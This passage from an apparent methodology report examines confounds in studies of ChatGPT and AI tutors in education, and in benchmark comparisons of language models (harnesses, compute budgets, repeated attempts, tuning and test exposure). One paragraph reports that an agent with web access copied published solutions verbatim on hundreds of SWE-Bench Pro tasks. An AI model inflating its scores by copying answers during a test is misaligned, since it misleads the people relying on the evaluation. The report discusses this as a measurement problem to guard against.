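| Practice with the test | Both groups, or neither, practised tasks like those in the test | Only the ChatGPT group practises choosing statistical tests, which the final test covers |
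| Study time | Both had the same time, the same upper limit or overlapping ranges | One group has 5–10 minutes and the other 15–20 |

The rule for teaching method was lenient. The coders treated all forms of feedback as equivalent, and they did not count ChatGPT's personalised answers as a confound because they considered them part of what ChatGPT offers. In one study that passed, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), students learning a technique for adjusting image contrast discussed it either with ChatGPT or with a teacher trained to teach through dialogue. The coders also dropped a planned check on whether both groups saw the same content, since ChatGPT's content depends on what students ask it. A study could therefore pass even if its ChatGPT group saw more relevant material.

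In a pilot with 31 comparisons, the coders agreed on only 60.33% of their codes. They then revised the categories, and two people independently coded every comparison. For the studies from Deng and colleagues, agreement was 83.10% on design and 82.86% on results. For the further studies from Wang and Fan, it was 80.67%. The coders settled the remaining differences by discussion. Initial agreement on study time stayed below 80%, largely because articles reported it ambiguously. The counts below are therefore approximate. The two columns overlap because 31 of Wang and Fan's articles were also in the other meta-analysis.

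| Matched; unmatched; unclear | Deng and colleagues (63 comparisons) | Wang and Fan (46 comparisons) |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching method | 11; 19; 33 | 4; 17; 25 |
| Practice with the test, where a study measured learning directly | 14; 6; 28 | 15; 4; 17 |
| Study time | 21; 4; 38 | 16; 2; 28 |
| All three together | 6; 20; 37 | 3; 17; 26 |

In the studies from Deng and colleagues, 18 of the 19 mismatches in teaching method and all six mismatches in practice favoured ChatGPT. Those 24 mismatches would tend to make ChatGPT look better than it is.

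It is harder to say whether mismatches between the groups produced the positive results. Of the 63 comparisons, 41 measured learning directly and did not let students use ChatGPT during the test. The ChatGPT group did significantly better in 27 of these. Of those 27, one was clearly comparable on all three controls, 11 were not comparable and 15 were unclear. The nine comparisons with no significant difference were similar, with none clearly comparable, two not comparable and seven unclear. Mismatches were more common in the 27 positive results (41%) than in these nine (22%), but chance could easily produce that gap with only nine comparisons in the second group. Only two of the 41 comparisons were clearly comparable, and the ChatGPT group did better in one and worse in the other. The audit gives good reason to doubt that ChatGPT itself caused the 27 positive results, but it can't establish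 that something else did.

### What missing information allows one to infer

Between 6 and 43 of the 63 comparisons met all three controls, depending on whether unclear cases are all counted as failures or all as successes. The true number is probably well inside that range, but the articles do not give enough information to determine it.

Study time was matched in 21 of the 25 comparisons where the reporting was clear, or 84%. The share is probably lower among the 38 unclear comparisons, because researchers who equalised study time have a reason to mention it, while those who gave the ChatGPT group an extra hour may not have thought about it. Someone could find out by writing to the researchers, which Lawson and colleagues suggest for future reviews.

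The studies described their control groups less fully than their ChatGPT groups. In 32 of the 63 comparisons, they described what the ChatGPT group did in enough detail for others to repeat it, but they did so for the control group in only 24. In another 20, they gave the control group little more than a label, such as "traditional instruction", so readers can learn little about what ChatGPT was compared with.

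Weidlich, Gasevic and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, had already audited a subset of the same studies. They required each study, at a minimum, to describe the treatment precisely, describe what the control group did, and use a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority met all three requirements. Weidlich also worked on the later audit, so the two are not fully independent. He and his colleagues point out that the pooled effect may understate ChatGPT's benefits as well as overstate them. It would understate them, for example, if some control groups had unusually good teachers.

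### Tests taken with ChatGPT still available

In 7 of the 48 comparisons from Deng and colleagues that measured learning directly, the ChatGPT group could use ChatGPT during the final test. The same was true of 8 of 36 comparisons from Wang and Fan. In one translation study, students in the ChatGPT group had ChatGPT translate the test passage, while the control group translated without any technology.

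A student who can translate half of a passage alone and four fifths of it with ChatGPT will score 30 percentage points higher with ChatGPT even after learning nothing. Lawson and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. The higher score is real, and a translation agency whose staff always have ChatGPT may want to know about it. It just isn't evidence of learning, which is the construct in the title of Deng and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Does ChatGPT enhance student learning?*

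Pupils' performance with an AI tutor and how much they learn can move in opposite directions. In a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, high-school pupils with access to a language model did better on mathematics practice problems than pupils without it, but worse on the final exam, when nobody had the model. A trial that tested them while they still had the model could easily have reported a benefit.

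Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, found a similar division in research relevant to schools. They identified 20 papers with strong causal evidence in a collection of more than 800. Students did significantly better at mathematics practice, programming and writing while they had the AI, but results were mixed when researchers tested them without it. The number of causal papers is growing fast, and Stanford SCALE counted 52 in its November 2026 update.

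An evaluator can measure both constructs by giving every pupil one test with the tool and another without it. If only the treated group has used the tool before, the test with the tool will also measure practice with it, so a fair comparison would let the control pupils try it beforehand. Asking pupils how much they have learned cannot replace the test without the tool. In laboratory experiments described below, students with access to a language model rated their learning about a third of a point higher on a five-point scale than their gains would explain.

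### Publication bias is a separate problem

*Publication bias* arises when studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published, which makes the average of the published studies too high. It is easily confused with confounding, which can also inflate a pooled effect. Suppose ChatGPT itself adds 0.1 standard deviations to test scores, and feedback that only the ChatGPT groups receive adds 0.4. If every study is published, there is no publication bias and the average effect is 0.5, but four fifths of it comes from the feedback. Now suppose every study matches its groups perfectly, so none has a confound, but journals publish only those that happened to get large effects. The average might again be 0.5. A statistical adjustment for publication bias can help only in the second case.

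František Bartoš and colleagues made such an adjustment to 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses of AI and learning in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026). It reduced the average effect to 0.196 standard deviations (95% credible interval 0.000 to 0.323), about a third of the unadjusted figure. The effects varied so widely that the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall, ran from −1.521 to 1.908. An average with this much variation around it is of little use to a school choosing a particular product. It also averages over whatever bundles the original researchers tested, so it cannot be read as the effect of AI alone.

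*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bartoš and others posted a reanalysis of Wang and Fan's meta-analysis six days after it appeared and found signs of substantial publication bias. The editors retracted the meta-analysis almost a year later, on 22 April 2026, because "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" undermined confidence in its conclusions. Some of its problems were visible in the list of studies. Among the 20 articles that were not also in the other meta-analysis, Lawson and colleagues found a duplicate, a retracted article, a study without a control group, and another meta-analysis. Pupils in two further studies never used ChatGPT themselves, because the researchers had only used it to prepare the lessons.

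The retraction removes the pooled figure of 0.87 from the evidence. It doesn't discredit the experiments behind that figure, most of which Deng and colleagues had also included, and it doesn't make them any better controlled.

Even an accurate average may combine uses of ChatGPT that are too different to pool. In some of these studies ChatGPT corrected grammar, and in others it acted as a tutor. According to Ben Williamson's commentary *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Patrick O'Neill audited 14 meta-analyses of AI in education and concluded that none had "a coherent construct".

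### Whether AI adds study time

Strohmaier and colleagues try to avoid these mistakes. They restrict their meta-analysis to generative AI and mathematics, repeat it every two months, and correct it openly. For the sixth version, in November 2026, they removed one study because its control group had used AI and another because it reported other researchers' data. Where a study had several control groups, they chose the one whose activities were most like the AI group's. The remaining 37 studies, with 6,061 participants, give an average effect of 0.52 (credible interval 0.32 to 0.72). They found weak evidence against publication bias, and adjusting for it gave 0.50, with an interval that reached down to zero.

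This is better evidence that the programmes helped pupils than either of the older meta-analyses provides. Whether the AI was responsible is less certain. Researchers had not randomised the pupils in 17 of the 37 studies, and the result also depended strongly on how schools used the AI:

| Role of the AI | Studies | Average effect (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups had a teacher, and one also had AI | 27 | 0.68 (0.46 to 0.89) |
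| Neither group had a teacher | 8 | 0.21 (−0.11 to 0.55) |
| AI replaced the control group's teacher | 4 | 0.09 (−0.35 to 0.52) |

The comparison in the last row comes closest to replacing one medium with another, and its small effect is what Clark would have expected. But the estimate comes from four studies, its interval is wide, and nobody knows whether the AI and the teachers used the same methods.

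Strohmaier and colleagues call the first row "supplement", which means only that both groups had a teacher, not necessarily that pupils used the AI in addition to their normal lessons. Suppose a class has four one-hour mathematics lessons a week. A study belongs in the first row if pupils use an AI tutor during those lessons, but also if they spend a fifth hour with it and so study for 25% longer than the control group. The 0.68 is an average over both arrangements, so we can't tell from it how much of the effect comes from extra time.

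The estimated effect was 0.39 for one hour of total session time and rose by 0.14 with each doubling, which implies about 0.81 for eight hours. This doesn't settle the question either, because an AI tutor may need several hours to make a difference, or the longer programmes may have given the treated pupils more extra study than the shorter ones did. Distinguishing these explanations would require the hours of study in both groups, but for about 60% of the comparisons they examined, Lawson and colleagues could not determine whether study time matched. Strohmaier and colleagues also warn that study characteristics may be confounded with one another, so longer programmes could differ from shorter ones in other ways.

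Trials that fit the AI into existing lessons avoid the problem. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Pupils used Khan Academy, an online collection of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during the schools' existing daily remedial mathematics sessions. Achievement rose by only 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

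The AI may have contributed little even to this small gain, because the treatment combined the tutor with Khan Academy's exercises. Oreopoulos and Low note that the gains resemble those from Khan Academy practice without AI. Pupils also made little use of the tutor, Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Such limited use can't account for much of the pupils' progress, though the tutor might have helped them more if they had used it more.

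An AI tutor can also reduce the time students spend on other work. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, randomised access to a tutor among 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland. Among sections of the same course, access lowered participation on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations and final grades by 0.37. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29, which was not significant at the 5% level. Some students may have moved their studying from the website to the tutor, so study time may have fallen less than participation. But the lower grades suggest that whatever students did instead of using the website was less useful.

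Whether an evaluator should hold study time constant therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the Maryland researchers had made everyone study the same number of hours, they might have learned more about the quality of the tutor's explanations. But they would have hidden the effect that matters most to a university, where students decide how long to study.

### An after-school programme in Nigeria

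One of the best-known trials of an AI tutor included extra study time in the treatment. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme for pupils in their first year of senior secondary school in Benin City. For six weeks, pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot that ran on GPT-4. They had 12 after-school sessions, according to Jaiyeola's *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*. ICTworks, a site about technology in international development, reports that teachers guided the pupils, suggested further prompts and led a short reflection at the end of each session. The comparison pupils received their usual education, according to the news site Ya Libnan.

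The trial was randomised, and the programme clearly worked. Pupils in the programme scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than their classmates on a test of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills, and 0.23 higher on English alone. The English result is the better measure of learning, because pupils who use a chatbot for six weeks will learn something about AI and computers, and their classmates had no comparable practice.

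The gain of 0.23 standard deviations is still the combined effect of 12 additional sessions of English, a teacher's attention during them, time to reflect, and Copilot. The trial had no group that stayed after school with the same teachers and worked from textbooks. If such a group had gained 0.15 standard deviations, Copilot's contribution would have been 0.08. If it had gained only 0.03, perhaps because tired pupils learn little from textbooks in the afternoon, Copilot's contribution would have been 0.20. The published result is consistent with both scenarios.

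Newspapers reported that pupils had made one and a half to two years' progress in six weeks. Such a figure comes from dividing the gain by what pupils in similar settings usually learn in a year, so the same gain produces a larger figure where pupils usually learn little. The figure also reflects the whole programme, whereas Jaiyeola's headline attributes the result to AI. San Martin and Sajid (2025) checked the paper for the World Bank and reproduced every table and figure from the original data and code. Their check makes errors in the calculations unlikely, but it does not show which part of the programme taught the pupils English.

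The effect of the bundle is a good estimand for a state government considering the same programme. The government would want a comparison with the textbook group only if it could run the after-school sessions without computers, which in many places would be cheaper and sometimes the only option.

### Same lesson, same forty-five minutes

*AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting, 2024) reports two laboratory experiments at a German university that held constant most of what varied in the Nigerian study. Students who were mostly new to the programming language Python spent exactly 45 minutes on the same 24 short lessons, each with an explanation, an example and an exercise. Half, chosen at random, could also ask a version of GPT-3.5 questions in a chat window. Everyone took a 20-question test before and after the lessons, without access to the model.

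In the first experiment, with 107 students, those with the model answered 5.4 more questions correctly on the second test than on the first, and those without it answered 4.8 more. In the second experiment, with 69 students, the gains were 5.0 and 4.2. Neither difference was significant. The pooled difference is about 0.7 of a question in the model's favour, with a margin of error of about one question either way. An effect of 0.23 standard deviations, the size found for English in Nigeria, would be about one question on this test, so the experiments are too small to show that Nigeria's gain came from the extra sessions instead of the chatbot.

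Lehmann and colleagues also did not isolate the medium in Clark's sense. Both groups had the same lessons and the same amount of time, but only one had anyone or anything to answer its questions. Under the rules that Lawson and colleagues used, this would probably count as a mismatch in teaching method. The study by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating the medium, because its control group could question a teacher. Lehmann and colleagues were asking a more practical question, which was what happens when students who work alone also have a chatbot, as most students now do.

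### The same model, used in different ways

An average effect close to zero can conceal both benefit and harm. The only difference between the two German experiments, an accidental one, was that students could copy and paste in the second. In the first, software on the laboratory's computers blocked this, so students had to type out any exercise they wanted the model to solve. When the researchers repeated the experiment three weeks later, students with the model sent it 7.7 messages on average, up from 4.5, and almost all of the increase consisted of requests for solutions. Students made 42% of such requests before attempting the exercise.

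Being able to paste helped students complete 1.7 more exercises in the 45 minutes. But among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste scored 1.4 questions lower on the final test. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Each request for an explanation was associated with a score about 0.25 higher, again among students who had completed the same number of exercises.

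These results are plausible but less solid than the main comparison. The researchers did not randomise who could paste or who asked for explanations, and they describe these analyses as exploratory. They also adjusted for the number of exercises completed, which the model affects, and this has the same weakness as adjusting for time per case in a trial of a decision aid. A student who completed 18 exercises by pasting in solutions may well be weaker than one who completed the same number with little help, and the test before the lesson can only partly correct for that. Without the adjustment, requests for explanations made no difference to the final score, and each request for a solution was associated with a score about 0.2 lower, which was not quite significant.

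Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 students on two university programming courses, using the similarity between a student's code and ChatGPT's as a sign of copying. They used ChatGPT outages as a source of variation in access that students did not choose. They estimate that handing in one answer identical to ChatGPT's lowered a student's grade on later questions by 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. At that rate, ten such answers would lower a grade by 0.6 in courses where the average was 0.95, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

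The experiment by Bastani and colleagues provides stronger evidence because it also tested a modified tutor, which largely avoided the harm to exam results that the ordinary version caused. The researchers had modified it both to make fewer errors and to avoid simply giving pupils the solutions, so the experiment cannot show which change protected the pupils. They would have needed to test a third version that made fewer errors but still gave pupils the answers.

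## Comparisons between models without human users

Many evaluations of AI systems involve no human users. A developer runs a new model on a benchmark, compares its score with an older model's, and attributes the difference to the new model or its training method. These tests have no users to train or discourage, so most of the confounds described so far disappear. But the new model is a treatment, like the health authority's assistant, and it too is often introduced along with other changes that could affect the result.

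The bundle includes the *harness*, also called a scaffold, which is the software that lets a language model work as an agent. It supplies the standing instructions, gives the model tools such as a command line or a browser, shortens the conversation when it grows too long, and determines when the run ends.

| What may change along with the model | Example |
|---|---|
| Harness | The new model runs in its developer's own coding product, the old one in a bare command-line loop |
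| Prompt | Researchers rewrite the instructions for the new model and reuse old ones for the other |
| Tools | Only the new model can search the web |
| Computing budget per answer | One model may use 100,000 tokens per task and the other 10,000 (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word) |
| Number of attempts | One model gets credit for the best of five answers, the other for its only answer |
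| Tuning effort | Engineers spend three weeks on one setup and an afternoon on the other |
| Exposure to the test | One model's training data included the questions, or thousands like them |

### Swapping the harnesses

Suppose model A solves 62% of a benchmark's tasks in harness X, and model B solves 70% in harness Y. The developer of B announces an improvement of 8 points. An independent evaluator then runs each model in the other harness:

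| | Harness X | Harness Y | Gain from Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62 | 69 | 7 |
| Model B | 64 | 70 | 6 |
| Gain from B | 2 | 1 | |

The average difference between the models is 1.5 points and the average difference between the harnesses is 6.5. Together they make up the 8 points that the developer announced. The two averages always add up in this way. If S(B,Y) is the score of model B in harness Y, then

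S(B,Y) − S(A,X) = model difference + harness difference

model difference = ½[S(B,X) − S(A,X)] + ½[S(B,Y) − S(A,Y)]

harness difference = ½[S(A,Y) − S(A,X)] + ½[S(B,Y) − S(B,X)]

However, the averages do not show whether the model and harness interact. If A had scored 62 in both harnesses, and B had scored 62 in X and 70 in Y, the formula would attribute 4 points to the model and 4 to the harness, although neither change alone would raise the score. Evaluators should therefore publish all four scores.

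The evaluator should also run each combination more than once, because agents rarely produce the same results twice. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite an experiment in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one model, tested twice in the same harness on a set of only 15 tasks, scored 73% on the first run and 87% on the second. The 1.5-point difference between A and B could easily be chance.

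### How far the harness moves current scores

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. They ran three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix real problems in open-source software. Changing the harness moved each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. In six of nine comparisons, two models swapped places when the harness changed.

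The design made a result like this likely, because the researchers chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and built the weakest harness with no way to retry after an error or shorten a long conversation. The changes in rank are also fragile. Each model attempted the 100 tasks twice, and three of the six reversals depend on a half-point gap, or one success in 200 attempts.

Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, using each harness as its developers ship it, and repeated many of the runs without changes. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome, success or failure, on a median of 13% of tasks. Rerunning the same harness also changed the outcome on 13% of tasks, and switching models changed it on 26%. Averaged over the seven models, no two harnesses differed significantly on these tasks.

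Some pairings of model and harness did stand out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's success rate on the other 445 tasks was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks. Testing only one of these models would have given a wrong general impression of OpenCode.

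*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) also found mostly small effects. It tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for one model, 1.7 for another and 7.5 for the third. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the model explained 2.7%. The two models with small gaps solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so their scores had little room to differ between harnesses.

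On medical tasks the harness mattered more. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, such as finding a fact in a long patient history or resolving an insurance denial. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in average scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. These percentages look much larger than those of Dan and colleagues partly because Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks first, which removes the variation between easy and hard tasks. In the two kinds of task that required a written answer, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent delivered one. When every harness had produced an answer, the scores were usually close.

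These results conflict less than they seem to, because each percentage depends on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. The harness will look decisive if the models are similar and the harnesses very different, and trivial in the opposite case. Leaderboard readers mostly care about models with close scores, and even a moderate harness effect can change the order of those models. On one leaderboard that Zhang and colleagues describe, the scores of six leading models spanned 4.9 points in a common harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference about twice as large as that span.

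A harness can also affect token use more than success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compared three harnesses with two models on 50 tasks. With the same model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, but one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Part of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens.

Studies differ on whether better models depend less on their harness. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on SWE-bench depending on the harness, while the later Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered the same prediction but found otherwise. Five models answered questions that required browsing, reading files and running code.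 The harness had the largest effect, 28 points, on Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, on the harder questions.

The 28-point gap leaves out attempts that a software fault interrupted. If those attempts count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simplest harness also had a different web tool from the other two, so the tool may explain some of the gap. Comparisons of harnesses, like comparisons of models, can have confounded treatments.

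### Computing budget and number of attempts

A model that is allowed to think for longer or try again can score higher without being a better model. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured both effects at the UK's AI Security Institute. They ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in the same harness on five benchmarks. They raised the token budget well above its usual level and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

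| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
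| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The gains from a larger budget are averages, and individual models varied widely. The figure for FrontierMath comes from only 12 problems. The gains from repeated submissions were measured generously, because a model got credit if any of its submissions was right. In half of the runs, it also learned after each submission whether it had succeeded. A person who doesn't know the answer could not always pick the right submission. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks.

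The number of attempts can easily reverse a comparison. If a model solves a task with probability p at each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 40% of the time will score 78% with three attempts and look better than a model that scores 60% with one. Real gains are smaller because a model tends to fail on the same tasks again, but extra attempts still raise its score.

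Equal budgets remove this confound, but the comparison still depends on the size of the shared budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually pulled ahead at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably, so a small budget can hide progress. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found that the ranking of models can reverse as the budget changes. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of budgets, which lets readers find the score for their own budget.

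Adjusting afterwards for the computing each model used is not a substitute, because it has the same weakness as adjusting for time per case in a trial with doctors. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), runs of the same agent and model tended to score higher when they used more of their computing budget, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs. The extra computing may have raised the scores, but an agent whose search is going well may also continue for longer and so use more computing.

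### Unequal tuning

Machine learning researchers ran into this problem well before there were agents. In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom carefully tuned the LSTM, a type of neural network from the 1990s, and found that it modelled text better than several newer designs that had been reported to outperform it. In 2018 Mario Lucic and colleagues found that, with enough tuning, most competing variants of image generators reached similar scores. Earlier papers had often compared a well-tuned new method with a poorly tuned old one and credited the gap to the new idea.

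With current agents, much of the tuning goes into prompts and harnesses. Starace notes that in its study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning the harness for two of the models and tuned it less for the rest. METR treats its figures as reasonable lower bounds on what the models can do. That is fair for each model separately, but the difference between two lower bounds is not a lower bound on the difference between the models. If A can score at least 62 and B at least 70, A may still be the better model.

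Even the quality of the connection between a harness and a benchmark can affect the score. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one, a gap of 54 points that would look like a major advance if it appeared between two models.

### Exposure to the answers and to similar tasks

Some agents find the answers during the test. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from public software projects whose solutions are online. When Dan and colleagues let agents use the internet, one leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. It solved only 237 of those tasks after the researchers blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects. The other 114 make up almost 16% of the original 731 tasks, so web access could have raised a model's score far more than better programming would. A prompt can also reveal answers. *The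 Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* mentions an official agent for τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, with worked examples in its prompt that overlap with the test.

Practice on similar tasks is harder to rule out than copying. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much it could matter for an earlier generation of models. They tested 56 base models, meaning models that their developers had not yet turned into chat assistants, on two benchmarks that were then standard. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers began around then to describe training practices that brought models closer to such tests, and fitted the equation

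A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the compute used to train it, c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing, r is the score from guessing, and ε is random error. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same training compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all 56 models the same further training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks. On GSM8K, models moved an average of 7.7 places in the ranking, and one moved 21 places.

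Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the heavy preparation, so it had not hidden real differences by bringing every model to about the same score. Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, which used only older models, the researchers compared prepared versions with the unprepared originals. The prepared versions had roughly the same advantage that the newer models had shown, and it disappeared once the researchers trained both groups further on the same kind of tasks. In the second, the researchers took two benchmarks on which newer models had no advantage and rewrote them with lettered options in the style of MMLU. The newer models then scored higher. When the researchers removed the options from MMLU, the newer models' advantage on it vanished. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple choice without knowing more, so here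 too the score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait.

The 7- and 19-point figures are for models that few people would choose today, but the method still applies. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, recommend equal preparation as a default part of benchmarking. This requires plenty of suitable training data, and outsiders can't do it when a developer won't let them train the model. Developers more often check for copied questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. Such a check can find reused questions, but it doesn't equalise practice on tasks of the same kind.

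### A common setup or the best setup for each model

An evaluator can defend either of two policies. A *common setup* gives every model the same harness, prompt, tools, budget and number of attempts. It supports a claim about the models under those conditions, such as "B scores 2 points higher than A in harness X". The *best setup for each* runs each model in the setup that suits it best, after equal effort to find that setup for every model. It supports a claim about the best systems people can currently build around the models. In the swap example, both models do best in harness Y, so B leads by 1 point. Neither policy supports the 8-point lead in the announcement, which came from running B in its better harness and A in its worse one.

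Zhang and colleagues want researchers who compare models to either fix the harness or vary it systematically, and to disclose it in either case. In their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses and most others in mini-SWE-agent. They correctly attribute each score to a system, meaning a model, a harness and an effort setting. *CUA-Lite* (2026), a platform for agents that operate a computer, has a separate harness for each of 14 model families.

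A common setup can favour one model, even though it seems the fairer of the two, most obviously if that model trained in the chosen harness. *DCAS* (2026) tested four open models in four harnesses. Each had received extra training on records of agents at work, and each did worse in at least one harness that it had not trained in. Their base models varied less across harnesses. Two of the four models failed completely in Claude Code until the researchers worked around a conflict between the models' conversation-length settings and a limit in the software. An evaluator who chose Claude Code as the common harness and did not investigate would have given both models a zero.

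The report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) warns that a model can overfit to one harness, and presents tests of the same model in several harnesses. The problem can be severe for models trained more narrowly. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), one model produced a valid submission only 17.7% of the time in a harness other than the one used to produce its training data.

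A harness can favour one model over another even if neither has trained in it. Wang and colleagues built a harness whose parts they could switch off one at a time. When they removed its planning tool, which kept a list of finished and unfinished steps in view, GPT-OSS-120B's score on browser tasks fell from 0.18 to 0 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score did not change. Removing the tool for both models would therefore change the gap between them by 0.18, even though both were treated the same way.

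Evaluators can test models in more than one common setup and check whether their ranking holds. Zhang and colleagues propose a minimum of two models in two harnesses, with the same tasks, budget and stopping rules throughout. Liu and Han would also rerun each unchanged combination, so that readers can compare the effect of a new harness with the effect of chance. Evaluators need to fix the harness version, as they would fix the assistant's version in a trial with users, because popular harnesses can change more than twice a day.

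Testing each model in its best setup has a different weakness, because nobody knows when to stop looking for a better setup. Evaluators need to define equal effort, for example as the same number of engineer-hours or trial runs per model, and should tune on separate tasks from the final test. If they tune on the test tasks, the search inflates the score. Suppose an evaluator tries three equally good harnesses, and chance moves each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high on average. The score of a model whose developer tried only one harness does not have this upward bias. Running the chosen setup again on fresh tasks removes the bias.

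A company choosing a coding agent can reasonably compare products as their developers sell them, at a price it is willing to pay. A researcher who says that a new training method produces better models needs to compare the models in a common setup, and preferably in several. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack usually learns more by testing it with the best setup and a large budget, because attackers can choose their own harness and try as often as they like. It would learn very little about that danger from a low score obtained with a small budget and an unsuitable harness.

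## Designs that separate the system from what comes with it

Running two models in two harnesses costs a developer little more than computing time. The health authority would have to recruit clinics for every combination of assistant and training it wanted to compare, so it has good reason to look for a design that answers its question with fewer groups. The table applies five designs to the clinic example, where accuracy is 60% with neither part, 64% with the assistant alone, 67% with training and case review alone, and 72% with everything. ("Training" in the table includes the case review.)

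| Design | What stays the same | Estimand in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Every clinic has the training | Assistant, in trained clinics: 72 − 67 = 5 points |
| Component removal | Every part except the one removed | Training, in clinics with the assistant: 72 − 64 = 8 points |
| Full factorial | Equal shares of the clinics with and without the assistant have the training | Assistant, averaged over trained and untrained clinics: 4.5 points |
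| Crossover | The people, and their training if all of them had it beforehand | Assistant, for trained clinicians compared with themselves: 5 points |
| Staged rollout | The training stays in place when the assistant arrives | Training: 67 − 60 = 7 points; then assistant, in trained clinics: 5 points |

### Adding one part or taking one away

In an *additive* design, every clinic gets the training and the case review, and randomly chosen clinics also get the assistant. The result applies only to clinics that have the training and the case review. In the earlier hypothetical case, where the assistant and the training catch the same mistakes, the measured effect of the assistant would be only 2 points, although it adds 9 when used alone.

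The design also fails if the parts that both groups are meant to share become different. Staff who have the assistant may spend the weekly review discussing its suggestions, so their meetings would no longer match the other group's. The authority could check for this by sending someone to sit in on a few of the meetings.

In *component removal*, which machine learning researchers call an ablation, one group gets the full package and each other group gets the package minus a different part. With only two parts, removing the assistant gives the same comparison as adding it. The design is more useful for large packages, because testing eight parts takes nine groups, whereas a factorial design would take 256.

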